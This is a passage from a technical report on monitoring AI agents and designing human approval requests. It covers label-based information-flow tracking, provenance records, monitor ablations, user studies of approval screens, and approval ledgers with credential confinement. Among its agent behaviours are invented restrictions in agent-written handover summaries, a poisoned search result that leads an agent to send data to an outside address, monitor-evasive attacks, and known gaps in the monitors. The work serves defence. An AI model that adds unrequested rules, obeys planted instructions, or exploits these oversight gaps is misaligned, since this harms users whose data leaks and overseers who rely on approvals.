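command label = conversation ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted.

Suppose the agent has read the vendor's note, which is untrusted but public. The invoice table is trusted, but only the user may read it. The exchange rates come from an untrusted public site. The join of these labels is "untrusted, readable only by the user", and FLOWSH puts it on the command's output and on every file the command writes, including report.csv. If the command changes an existing file, FLOWSH joins the new label with the old one, so overwriting a secret file with public text doesn't make the file public.

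The labels have to last longer than the conversation. FLOWSH stores each label in the file system's record of the file, where it stays through a restart and applies whichever path leads to the file. Commands inside the shell can't edit the labels. Three days later, an agent in a new session may open report.csv with no memory of the invoices, but its command still inherits the label. If the agent tries to upload the file to a site that isn't among the permitted readers, FLOWSH blocks the upload until the user approves it.

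Memory stores need the same treatment because agents use them to carry information between sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* gives an example in which an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and retrieves it on the fourth for an operations report. A monitor that discards its labels after the first session cannot connect the report with the forecast. The paper's tracker, NeuroTaint, saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves the text.

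File accesses can arrive faster than FLOWSH processes them, so it pauses the command when its buffer is three-quarters full. If FLOWSH still loses an entry, it treats the command as if it could have read any file and applies the strictest label. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a similar kernel-based tracker that rebuilds the provenance graph separately while the program keeps running. This is faster, but the graph may be slightly out of date when the agent tries to send something. FLOWSH instead stops the command and processes all waiting entries before it checks a network request.

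Such care slowed agents down in tests by Kim and colleagues. A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH, compared with 61 to 78 in a permissive sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer overall.

A label of this kind also gives an approver little evidence. "Untrusted, readable only by the user" is a good reason to stop the upload, but it doesn't identify the invoices as the source. FLOWSH accepts other kinds of label, so a designer could make each label a list of sources and join labels by merging the lists. This would amount to Hossain and colleagues' lineage rule. The approver would then know where the data came from, but would still need the event record to learn what the agent did with it.

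### How much each part of the record contributes

In Hossain and colleagues' scripted test, the full monitor raised an alert for 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%). The researchers then removed parts of the monitor, or made its job harder, and measured the effect on the 80 cumulative violations. In separate runs with Llama-3.1-8B, they counted how often an attack still led to a forbidden action when the monitor blocked every action it labeled a violation or "unknown".

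| Version | Cumulative violations found | False alerts on 120 harmless actions | Forbidden actions carried out in 120 attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 of 80 (86.2%) | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 of 80 (60.0%) | 6 | 18 |
| No accumulated state | 16 of 80 (20.0%) | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 15 | 27 |
| Partial records | 51 of 80 (63.8%) | 8 | 8 |
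| Attacks adapted to evade the monitor | 60 of 80 (75.0%) | 5 | 12 |

With no monitor blocking actions, the agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of the 120 attack runs.

The accumulated state consists of the lineage graph and a running account of resources, recipients and permissions. Without this state, the monitor can judge little more than the current call, and it found only one in five cumulative violations. With only the lineage links missing, it found 48. A simple account of what the agent has touched and shared is therefore enough to detect many cumulative violations, but the monitor found another 21 only when it also had a record of which file came from which.

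The user's restriction was just as important. Without it, the monitor missed most violations and raised three times as many false alerts, because it could only react to actions that looked sensitive in general. The record should therefore include the restriction in the user's original words.

Partial records weakened security less than the drop in detection suggests. The monitor found 18 fewer violations, but forbidden actions rose only from six to eight, probably because many gaps produced an "unknown", which the monitor also blocked. This blocking also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

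These percentages are less precise than they look. The 80 cumulative cases are five variants each of 16 templates, so the 11 that the full monitor failed to flag could come from as few as three templates. The cases were also scripted, and the main tests assumed complete, trustworthy records. The ranking of the parts is more believable than the exact figures because the differences between the parts are large.

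### Effects outside the monitor's reach

The monitor can only record effects it can observe. An agent might save report.csv to a folder that another program copies to a shared drive. The record would show an ordinary write but not the disclosure by the other program. Hossain and colleagues make no guarantee for unfamiliar tools or side effects their recorder can't observe.

FLOWSH deals with this by running commands in a sandbox that ends background processes and blocks communication through channels FLOWSH doesn't monitor. This keeps the record complete inside the shell, but FLOWSH can't track a file that leaves the computer. It labels downloads by the site they come from, so a private file that the agent uploads with permission and later downloads could return with a public label.

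For tools outside such a sandbox, Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. For email, this could be the log of the mail gateway through which all outgoing messages pass. If the gateway delivered a message that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. This check comes too late to stop that message, but it can reveal the gap before the next approval relies on the agent's log.

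### Influence that leaves no copy

Data can also affect an action without appearing in it. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent*, an agent searches the web and normally passes the results to a program that runs code. One poisoned search result, disguised as a compliance update, contains an instruction to submit all results to an outside address first. The agent complies and sends its ordinary research results, so comparing the sent data with the poisoned page wouldn't reveal that the page influenced the decision.

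After a run, NeuroTaint tests for such influence by replacing the suspect text with neutral text and checking whether the agent would still make the call. Its audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per step, so a monitor might be able to run the same test while an approval is pending, though the paper includes no such experiment.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent provenance, sorts provenance links by whether they are recorded, inferred or reported by the agent. The software running the agent can directly record that a call used or produced a file. Whether the file changed the agent's decision has to be inferred by replaying the run, removing an input or tracking information flow. An agent's statement that it relied on a source is the weakest evidence, because the agent may cite text it didn't use. Wang and colleagues therefore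 advise designers to log each step and put the remaining effort into making runs replayable, since logging every word would take more resources and still not show what influenced the agent.

The monitor should store how each link was established, so that an approver can tell observations from judgements that may be wrong. For example, "the script opened the invoice table" is an observation, while "the vendor's note caused the email" is a judgement.

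The survey also found no reported protection against tampering with the records of the systems it reviewed, and no benchmark in its catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action. It covers works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed systems that do better.

### Too many ancestors

The lineage rule is as prone to label creep as FLOWSH's labels, so a file's recorded ancestry can include sources that contributed nothing. *Sightline* examined model calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs to a prompt had no effect on the output. Its method uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each part of a text, to estimate which inputs the model used. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, the method removed 43.9% to 65.6% of false flows, depending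 on the model.

That miss rate holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set it, and an attacker has a reason to make them different. The paper also proves that an input can determine the output even if the model gives it very little attention. A monitor should therefore keep the full ancestry for enforcing rules. It could store the estimate beside each link to help an approver find the most likely sources first.

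### Private data in the record

A record detailed enough to reveal a data leak can itself expose sensitive data. If it stores every argument and result, it will contain the invoice rows, the text of emails and perhaps passwords. Wang and colleagues list privacy exposure among the drawbacks of more detailed records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends logging selectively and controlling who may read the logs.

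A monitor can store less by keeping a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, instead of its contents. In an example Zhao constructed, the agent's log and the mail gateway's log both hold the hash of an attachment, so an auditor can confirm that they refer to the same file without opening it. But an approver can't tell from a hash that report.csv contains raw rows. To let the approver check this, the monitor must keep the file or a link to a protected copy.

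The entries in the record therefore need their own labels, and the monitor has to check these against the approver's permissions as it would for any other reader. If the approver is an administrator who isn't allowed to read the invoices, the monitor can reveal that report.csv came from the invoices, but it has to withhold the rows or find an approver who is allowed to see them.

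## What the approver must see

By the time the agent asks to email report.csv, the monitor may have recorded dozens of events, most of them irrelevant to the decision. The approver may spend only half a minute on the request, so the monitor has to pick out the few facts that could change the decision and fit them on one screen.

### What requests usually contain

Most approval requests describe the next action and little else. Approvals in Microsoft's Agent Framework name only a tool and a label. Microsoft calls them "coarse" and leaves a fuller answer to "why was I asked to approve this?" to later versions. For the invoice email, the user would learn that the agent had tried to send something after reading private data. That is also true of the honest report, so it doesn't help the user tell the two apart.

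Requests from coding agents often consist of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to the damage in 31 of them. These requests showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

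Many people don't read the whole request either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on requests, 47.7% believed they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 31.8% checked the named file, and 25.2% focused on the command or title. In the invoice case, they would learn nothing about the rows from the name report.csv.

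Users who dislike such requests have few alternatives. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control.

### What an adequate request contains

Hossain and colleagues designed their approval screen around four principles: restate the user's restriction, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, and let the approver check every claim. For a history-dependent rule, following these principles means showing the approver six items.

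The approver should see the rule, or the user's restriction, in its original words. A user who wrote "summary totals only" in the morning may remember by the afternoon only that the auditor was to get a report. A paraphrase can also change the rule, especially if the agent writes it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that some of the summaries agents wrote when handing over a task contained restrictions nobody had set. Replacing the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' standing instructions with a more specific one reduced the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8%, and in a fresh set of tests from 1.8% to 0.3%. The monitor should therefore copy the restriction from the user's own message. If a rule exists only as code, its author should write a plain sentence to go with it.

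The request also needs to show the exact tool, the file and the recipient's full address, taken from the call the monitor is holding. A loose description of the action leaves the approver to guess what the agent will do. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected.

The screen should show only the earlier steps that are relevant to the action. The monitor can select them automatically from the event numbers stored with its verdict. For the invoice email, these are the steps in which the agent selected the raw rows and wrote them to report.csv. The screen can link to the many steps in which the agent matched invoices to payments instead of showing them.

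The approver learns from the provenance whose data the action would use and who may read it. This may be the decisive information for a payment, because an account number from a stranger's email looks just like one from the user's contacts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 45.8% of respondents wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed.

One sentence should then state the combined consequence, since no single fact in the invoice case looks wrong. It should also state whether the effect is permanent, as it is here, because the user can't take back an email once the auditor has it. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners considered whether they could undo an action, and recommend that requests include this information.

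Finally, the approver must see any gap in the evidence. If a tool kept no record of the files it opened, the displayed history is shorter but looks no more suspicious. An approver who reads "The monitor has no record of which files this tool opened" has a reason to open the attachment before answering.

### Two requests for the same email

A conventional request for the invoice email might read:

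> The assistant wants to send an email.
> To: the external auditor
> Attachment: report.csv
> Allow or deny?

An adequate one might read as follows, with invented details:

| Part | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only." |
| Waiting for your answer | Send one email, with report.csv attached, to the external auditor at the address in your contacts |
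| Steps that matter | Step 6: selected 214 rows from the invoice table. Step 7: wrote them to report.csv. No recorded step added them up. |
| Source of the data | The invoice table, which only you may read |
| Not known | Whether a vendor's note, opened at step 5, led the agent to copy the rows |
| If you allow this | The auditor will receive 214 individual invoice rows. You cannot undo this. |

The user could answer the second request by reading only the instruction and the last line. The other lines are there for checking, so the user should be able to open the file and each numbered step from the screen. Hossain and colleagues use a similar layout, with the user's restriction at the top, the consequence just above the buttons and the supporting events highlighted.

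The same format works for an honest report. If the agent had added up the rows by supplier, the last line might read "The auditor will receive 12 totals, one for each supplier." The user could then decide whether supplier totals count as a summary.

### A test of four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether such evidence leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each participant answered 12 approval requests, half harmless and half rule-breaking, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from workflows of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement.

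The conventional screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the call. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, showed the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events to a statement of the consequence.

The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of rule-breaking requests that participants approved. A screen could lower this rate by making people refuse everything, so the researchers also counted how many harmless requests participants approved.

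| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing the approver more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional screen and the full log, out of a total drop of 30.8. Showing the exact arguments alone accounted for about half of the 22.5 points. A third of the violations were local, so a detail such as the recipient could reveal them.

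The gain from arranging the facts is less certain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the Ledger. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger. Under their model, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher (the 95% credible interval). The Ledger may have prevented many unsafe approvals, prevented none, or caused a few. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

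Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Comprehension was better with the Ledger too, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Both screens were more work to use than the conventional screen, which scored 27.3 on a standard workload scale, compared with 43.0 for the Ledger and 44.3 for the log.

The small decline in harmless approvals could matter a lot in practice, where violations are rarer than in the study. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 break a rule and people behave as they did in the test. They would approve five or six of the 10 violations with the conventional screen, and two or three with the Ledger. But they would also refuse about 140 of the 990 harmless requests with the Ledger, compared with about 83 with the conventional screen. The Ledger would therefore prevent about three bad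 approvals but add nearly 60 wrong refusals. This may be worthwhile if a leak would be very harmful, but not if a user only wants to keep an internal report short. People might also behave differently when nearly every request is harmless.

The Ledger didn't help with the hardest violations, those involving a dependency across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the Ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Across all cumulative violations, they approved 22 of 80 with the Ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of several files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, such as "invoice table → work.csv → report.csv → auditor", but have not tested either.

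### Faster checking, same mistakes

A diagram can cause problems if it makes the agent's work look orderly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 technology workers, that tested whether people could find errors in a web-browsing agent's trace, its record of steps and reasons.

The first study used the agent's ordinary display. In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. The display had plenty of text and screenshots, but participants found it repetitive and hard to return to after a break.

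The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its sources, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. A diagram for an approval request should therefore trace the data rather than the agent's plan, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still attach the wrong file.

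For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
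| Average time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. So the new display helped them find errors sooner but not find more of them, and it made them more confident about the wrong answers they missed. The study had only 12 participants, so even the improvement in speed is uncertain.

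The false confidence may have come partly from the ticks. They were based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The Ledger avoids this source of error because it derives the consequence from events recorded outside the model. The study's participants also judged finished answers, whereas an approver decides whether to allow an action. The study still shows that a clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

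People can also be wrongly confident after checking for themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the checks that came with the task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

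Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in many cases they only reran an example or asked the agent to look over its own work. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. Across all the tasks, participants found evidence of this kind through targeted checks in only 35 cases, and misread it in five of those.

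A good approval request could help at both points. The monitor can supply the decisive fact, such as the missing addition step in the invoice case, so the approver doesn't have to guess where to look. The sentence on the consequence connects that fact to the decision, making it harder to misread. This supports the design of the Ledger, but the evidence is indirect because participants in this study reviewed code without such help.

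### Whether to summarise

Approvers may not read a full log, which is a good reason to summarise it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the Ledger also did well on the longest workflows, where reading a log takes the most effort. In these 12-step workflows, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the Ledger and 20 of 60 with the log.

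Hossain and colleagues themselves make the case against summaries, calling the consequence statement "a new point of trust" because an approver who relies on it will also rely on its mistakes. All the statements in their user study were correct, so they want a follow-up study with wrong or incomplete ones to see whether approvers notice. Without it, nobody knows how much of the Ledger's apparent benefit would remain if the monitor were faulty.

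An experiment on a related task suggests that the content of the summary matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read a different model's explanation of the answer.

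| Help provided | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% |

An ideal checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. The group with explanations worked fastest but accepted far more, and was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than the other two groups. These participants didn't trust the explanations more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article. The selected paragraphs saved time without this effect.

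Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, so their experiment shows the danger of explanations written to persuade the user to accept. An agent's account of why its email is appropriate would be one example. A statement such as "The auditor will receive 214 individual invoice rows" is different because it describes an effect and leaves the judgement to the user. It is closer to the selected paragraphs, although it still combines several facts into one claim.

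For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over those with the paragraphs was not statistically significant. This resembles the Ledger's failure on violations that span several steps, and is a reason to keep the complete record available to the approver.

The evidence favours a short factual summary over a bare log or an explanation by the agent, if the approver can check the summary easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correction took extra effort. So an approver should be able to open the attachment with one click, and denying a request should take no more work than allowing it. A designer can also reduce the risk of invented claims by having the monitor fill in a sentence template from recorded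 events instead of having a model write the summary.

### Whether to show a verdict

Even if the monitor has concluded that the email breaks the user's rule, the Ledger does not display that verdict. Hossain and colleagues left it out so that the Ledger and the log would contain the same facts. The study therefore can't show whether displaying the verdict would have improved decisions or made people follow the monitor blindly.

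The best reason to show the approver why an action was flagged is that they should understand what approving it means. Suppose an agent asks to sell shares without the recent approval that its rule requires. The monitor can establish with certainty that this approval is missing. If the request leaves this out, the approver may take the sale for a routine step and not realise that allowing it makes an exception to the rule.

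With a restriction like "summary totals only", the monitor's verdict is an interpretation, and its errors matter more. When violations are rare, a red "violation" banner can be wrong most of the time even if the monitor is fairly accurate. Approvers who believed the banner would refuse many legitimate actions, and those who learned to ignore it might miss real violations.

For interpretive rules, the request should put the restriction next to the fact that triggered the alert, as in "You asked for summary totals only. This file contains individual rows." The approver can then see why the monitor flagged the action and can disagree. For mechanical rules, the request can just state that the action breaks the rule.

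Showing that an action passed a check is riskier than showing a warning. People confidently missed errors that appeared alongside the green ticks and passing checks described above. If the monitor has checked three conditions but couldn't check a fourth, the request should name the unchecked condition instead of displaying three ticks.

Leaving out a recommendation isn't enough to make people careful. In the study of a simulated day, Yan described each action neutrally and didn't recommend approval. The published figures imply that participants who judged every action separately still approved about 40% of those that went beyond the user's request. They knew what the user had asked for, so the difficulty wasn't only a lack of context.

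### Approvers who did not set the task

The approval request for the invoice email is written for the person who instructed the agent. In a company, a manager or security administrator may answer it instead. They need to see the user's full request, the reason for the task and the name of whoever wrote the rule. "Summary totals only" could be for convenience or part of a confidentiality agreement, and an outsider can't tell which from the wording.

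AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. The impact assessment is especially useful to an outsider, who may not know what the auditor could do with the rows or what harm a delay would cause. A request that includes the agent's reasoning should label it as the agent's claim and keep it separate from the recorded facts, which are more reliable.

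The approver may also lack technical knowledge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that designers test whether a non-expert could understand from the request what authority an approval would give the agent. A request to "add the auditor as an editor of the finance folder" might fail this test. "The auditor will be able to read and change all 340 files in this folder" would be more likely to pass.

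Approvers still need to know the subject, however plainly a request is written. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a system can't rely on approvers to recognise when they don't know enough to judge a request. It should send questions about invoices to someone who understands invoices, even if an administrator would answer sooner.

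Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. In the aquarium task, the ticket price varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one weekends only. None had mentioned this in advance, so an approver who didn't set the task would have had to guess. The request therefore needs a way to pass a question back to the user. Several participants also told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. For the invoice email, a third option could be "Send totals instead."

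An outside approver may not have permission to read the data. The request can then describe the file without revealing its contents, for example as "214 rows, with columns for supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account". The approver can tell from this that the file contains more than totals.

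## Tying the approval to the action that runs

Suppose the agent has added up the invoices properly, and report.csv contains 12 supplier totals. The user opens the file, decides that the totals count as a summary and allows the email. That approval covers one file, one recipient and one series of steps. If the agent then rewrites report.csv with the raw rows, a system that has stored only "the user allowed report.csv" will send those rows. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents three agent products in which the action that runs can differ from the action a person approved.

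The remedy is to compare the approval with the action just before the action takes effect. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for doing this with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, publishing an article or merging code into a shared project.

### From the user's answer to a ledger entry

The design treats each such action as a transaction, a unit of work with fixed inputs. When the transaction begins, a program called the transaction manager fixes which version of the rules applies and records the current state of the approval ledger, a list of decisions that trusted software can add to but not rewrite.

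Next, a validator checks the plan, which maps the steps the agent may take and their order. Every route to the email must pass through the right approval. For example, reports with suppliers' bank details might need the finance manager's approval, and other reports only the user's. The validator rejects the plan if either route can reach the email without approval, or if the route for reports with bank details requires only the user's.

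When the agent reaches the approval step, the system stores an exact copy of everything the rules require the approver to see, together with the version of the software that displayed it. For the invoice email, this could be report.csv, the recipient, the user's restriction and the relevant earlier steps. An auditor can later use this record to reconstruct the approver's screen, but not what the approver learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call.

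The user's answer then becomes a ledger entry that records the approver, the decision, the time, the rule version, the frozen evidence and the hash of the artifact (the file or other item that the action will use). A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the file, steps or rules that her approval covered.

### Four checks before the email leaves

A component called the adapter performs the action. It sends the email only if four conditions hold:

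| Condition | What the adapter checks |
|---|---|
| Path | The agent followed a route in the validated plan, and the approval which that route requires lies on it |
| Rules | The approver answered under the rule version and ledger state fixed at the start of the transaction |
| Artifact | The item about to go out has the same hash as the one in the ledger entry |
| Reuse | If the approval rests on an earlier decision or an automatic rule, that basis is valid for this case |

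The last condition doesn't matter for the invoice email, because the user made a fresh decision. For the path condition, the adapter needs a reliable list of the steps the agent took. The trusted software that runs the workflow supplies this list, or the validator rebuilds it from signed records, so the list never comes from the model.

If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the email. If the fault is in the path, the plan goes back to the validator. A missing or invalid approval can lead to a new request. The adapter can use an approval only once per transaction. If the mail service fails after the user has approved, the adapter retries with an identifier derived from the ledger entry, so that a mail service that supports such identifiers can recognise and ignore a duplicate.

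A check made moments before an action can be out of date when the action runs. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three systems by changing the relevant facts just after a successful check. All three still made the unauthorised change when the check was a separate step, but none did when the check and the change formed a single indivisible operation.

### Why the agent must not hold the credential

These checks are useless if the agent can bypass the adapter. Sending an email or merging code requires a credential, such as a password or an access token. Before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also held the login that authorised it. With an agent, a person approves the merge but the agent may hold the credential, so it could merge the code without approval.

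Bindschaedler and colleagues call their solution credential confinement, meaning that only the adapter holds the credential for the protected action. They describe three ways to arrange this, which a designer can combine. The transaction manager can issue the adapter a short-lived token that works only for one transaction, one action and one file hash. A network barrier can stop the agent from reaching the mail server except through a proxy that checks approvals. A sandbox can hide the credential from the agent's tools and allow them only to ask the adapter to act.

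If the credential is confined, an attacker who controls the agent can block the email but can't forge an approval for it. The protection fails if the attacker controls the adapter or another trusted component, or if the agent has another way to send the file. Many current agents don't confine credentials this way. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the commands they run can typically access the user's own credentials. The design assumes that whoever deploys the agent has already confined them.

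### Three changes to report.csv

If the agent edits report.csv after the user approves it, the approval lapses because the file's hash changes and the artifact check fails. This happens even if the agent only corrected a supplier's name, because the adapter can't distinguish a harmless correction from the addition of 214 raw rows. The artifact has to be the whole message, not only the attachment, for the same protection to cover the recipient and the text of the email.

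The adapter uses the version of the rule fixed when the transaction began. An approval given under an old version can't authorise an email in a transaction that started under a new one. But if the company bans supplier totals while a transaction is open, the approved email can still go out under the old rule. Fixing the version makes it clear afterwards which rules applied, but a company that tightens a rule after a leak will probably want the change to take effect at once. It would then have to cancel open transactions and ask for approval again.

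Other designs tie the approval to current conditions. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a company approves an invoice payment and then blocks the vendor. The approval lapses, although the invoice and the payment command have not changed. For high-impact actions, *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires a single-use approval tied to the exact action, its parameters and the session.

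In the third case, the agent opens the payroll file after the user has approved the email. The hash of report.csv stays the same, so the result depends on the plan. If the plan contains no such step, the path check fails and the adapter blocks the email. If the plan allows that step between the approval and the email, the route is valid and includes the required approval, so the adapter sends the email. To prevent this, the plan's author has to place the approval after the last step that could matter, or require another approval on any route that includes the payroll file.

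### Why a matching hash is not enough

In the payroll case, the message was complete before the agent opened the payroll file, so it can't contain payroll data. This is a good argument against asking for approval again when the message is fixed. But it doesn't cover the many actions whose effects depend on more than their content.

Suppose the agent asks to send the auditor a link to a shared folder, and the user agrees. The agent then copies the payroll file into that folder. The message and its hash are unchanged, but the auditor can now read the payroll. Similarly, a user might make an exception to the $5,000 cap on transfers for one that brings the total to $6,000. If another transfer of $2,000 goes through first, the approved transfer would bring the total to $8,000. In both cases the user accepted a particular consequence, and later steps changed it without changing the call.

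However, an approval tied to every detail of the situation lapses too easily. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval was valid only for the current version of a support ticket. Five models each requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a script standing in for the approver allowed both. The first change created a new version of the ticket, so the system refused the second in all five cases.

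For a history-dependent rule, the monitor could instead repeat its check just before the action and compare the consequence with the one the approver saw. If the agent has only opened the canteen menu since then, the consequence is the same and the approval can stand. If the auditor would now receive data from a new private source, the monitor should request approval again. Hossain and colleagues tie an approval to the call's arguments and call for a new check if those change. That would catch a new recipient, but it would miss the payroll file in the shared folder because the arguments would be the same.

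### When the approver edits the action

An approver may want to correct an action instead of refusing it. For example, the user might delete a column of bank details from report.csv and then allow the email. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues records such an edit as three hashes:

(hash of the original, hash of the change, hash of the result).

Before adding the entry to the ledger, the system checks that applying the change to the agent's original version produces exactly the recorded result. The adapter then accepts only that result, so the agent can't use the approval to send the original. The entry also lets an auditor distinguish the agent's work from the user's.

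An edit can itself break a rule, for instance if the user adds a recipient who isn't allowed to see the totals. The four conditions establish only that the edited version is the one the user approved, so the monitor should also check it against the rules, as it would any other action.

The agent also needs notice of the edit, and current toolkits for building agents differ in whether they provide it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a mode in which the model receives the result with a note that a reviewer replaced the call. The note includes the version that ran and an instruction not to repeat the original. In a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the model gets the result of the edited call but no notice of the change. Without that notice, an agent might wrongly tell the user that the auditor has the bank details, or find that they are missing and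 send them again.

Even with notice, LangChain warns, large edits may cause the model to rethink its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. For a major change, it may be safer to refuse the call with an explanation and let the agent make a new request. Developers can also turn editing off for particular tools, as LangChain's example does for database commands.

### GitHub reviews and command prompts

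On GitHub, a developer proposes changes in a pull request, and branch protection can require a reviewer to approve it before anyone merges it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the diff, the exact set of changes, when the reviewer approves the pull request. A project can set GitHub to dismiss the approval as out of date if the diff later changes.

GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) extended this to changes in the merge base, the version of the code from which the proposal branched off. GitHub also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same code, so an approval counted only towards the pull request the reviewer had approved. Administrators are exempt from branch protection by default, though.

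GitHub's check resembles the artifact condition, but it doesn't cover the path, the rule version or a frozen copy of the evidence. A prompt that asks the user to approve a command covers less. Claude Code, for example, shows the user a command such as "npm test", which runs a project's tests. According to Anthropic, the user can allow it once or save a rule for commands that match its wording. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that such prompts leave no approval record for a later check to compare with the action.

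LangChain lets a developer write a condition for when a call should wait for a person, and evaluates that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the call runs even if the person refused it. LangChain therefore tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call. A condition based on history may not, because the history can change while the person decides. The developer should save the monitor's first verdict and reuse it when the agent resumes.

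### Tests without a deployment

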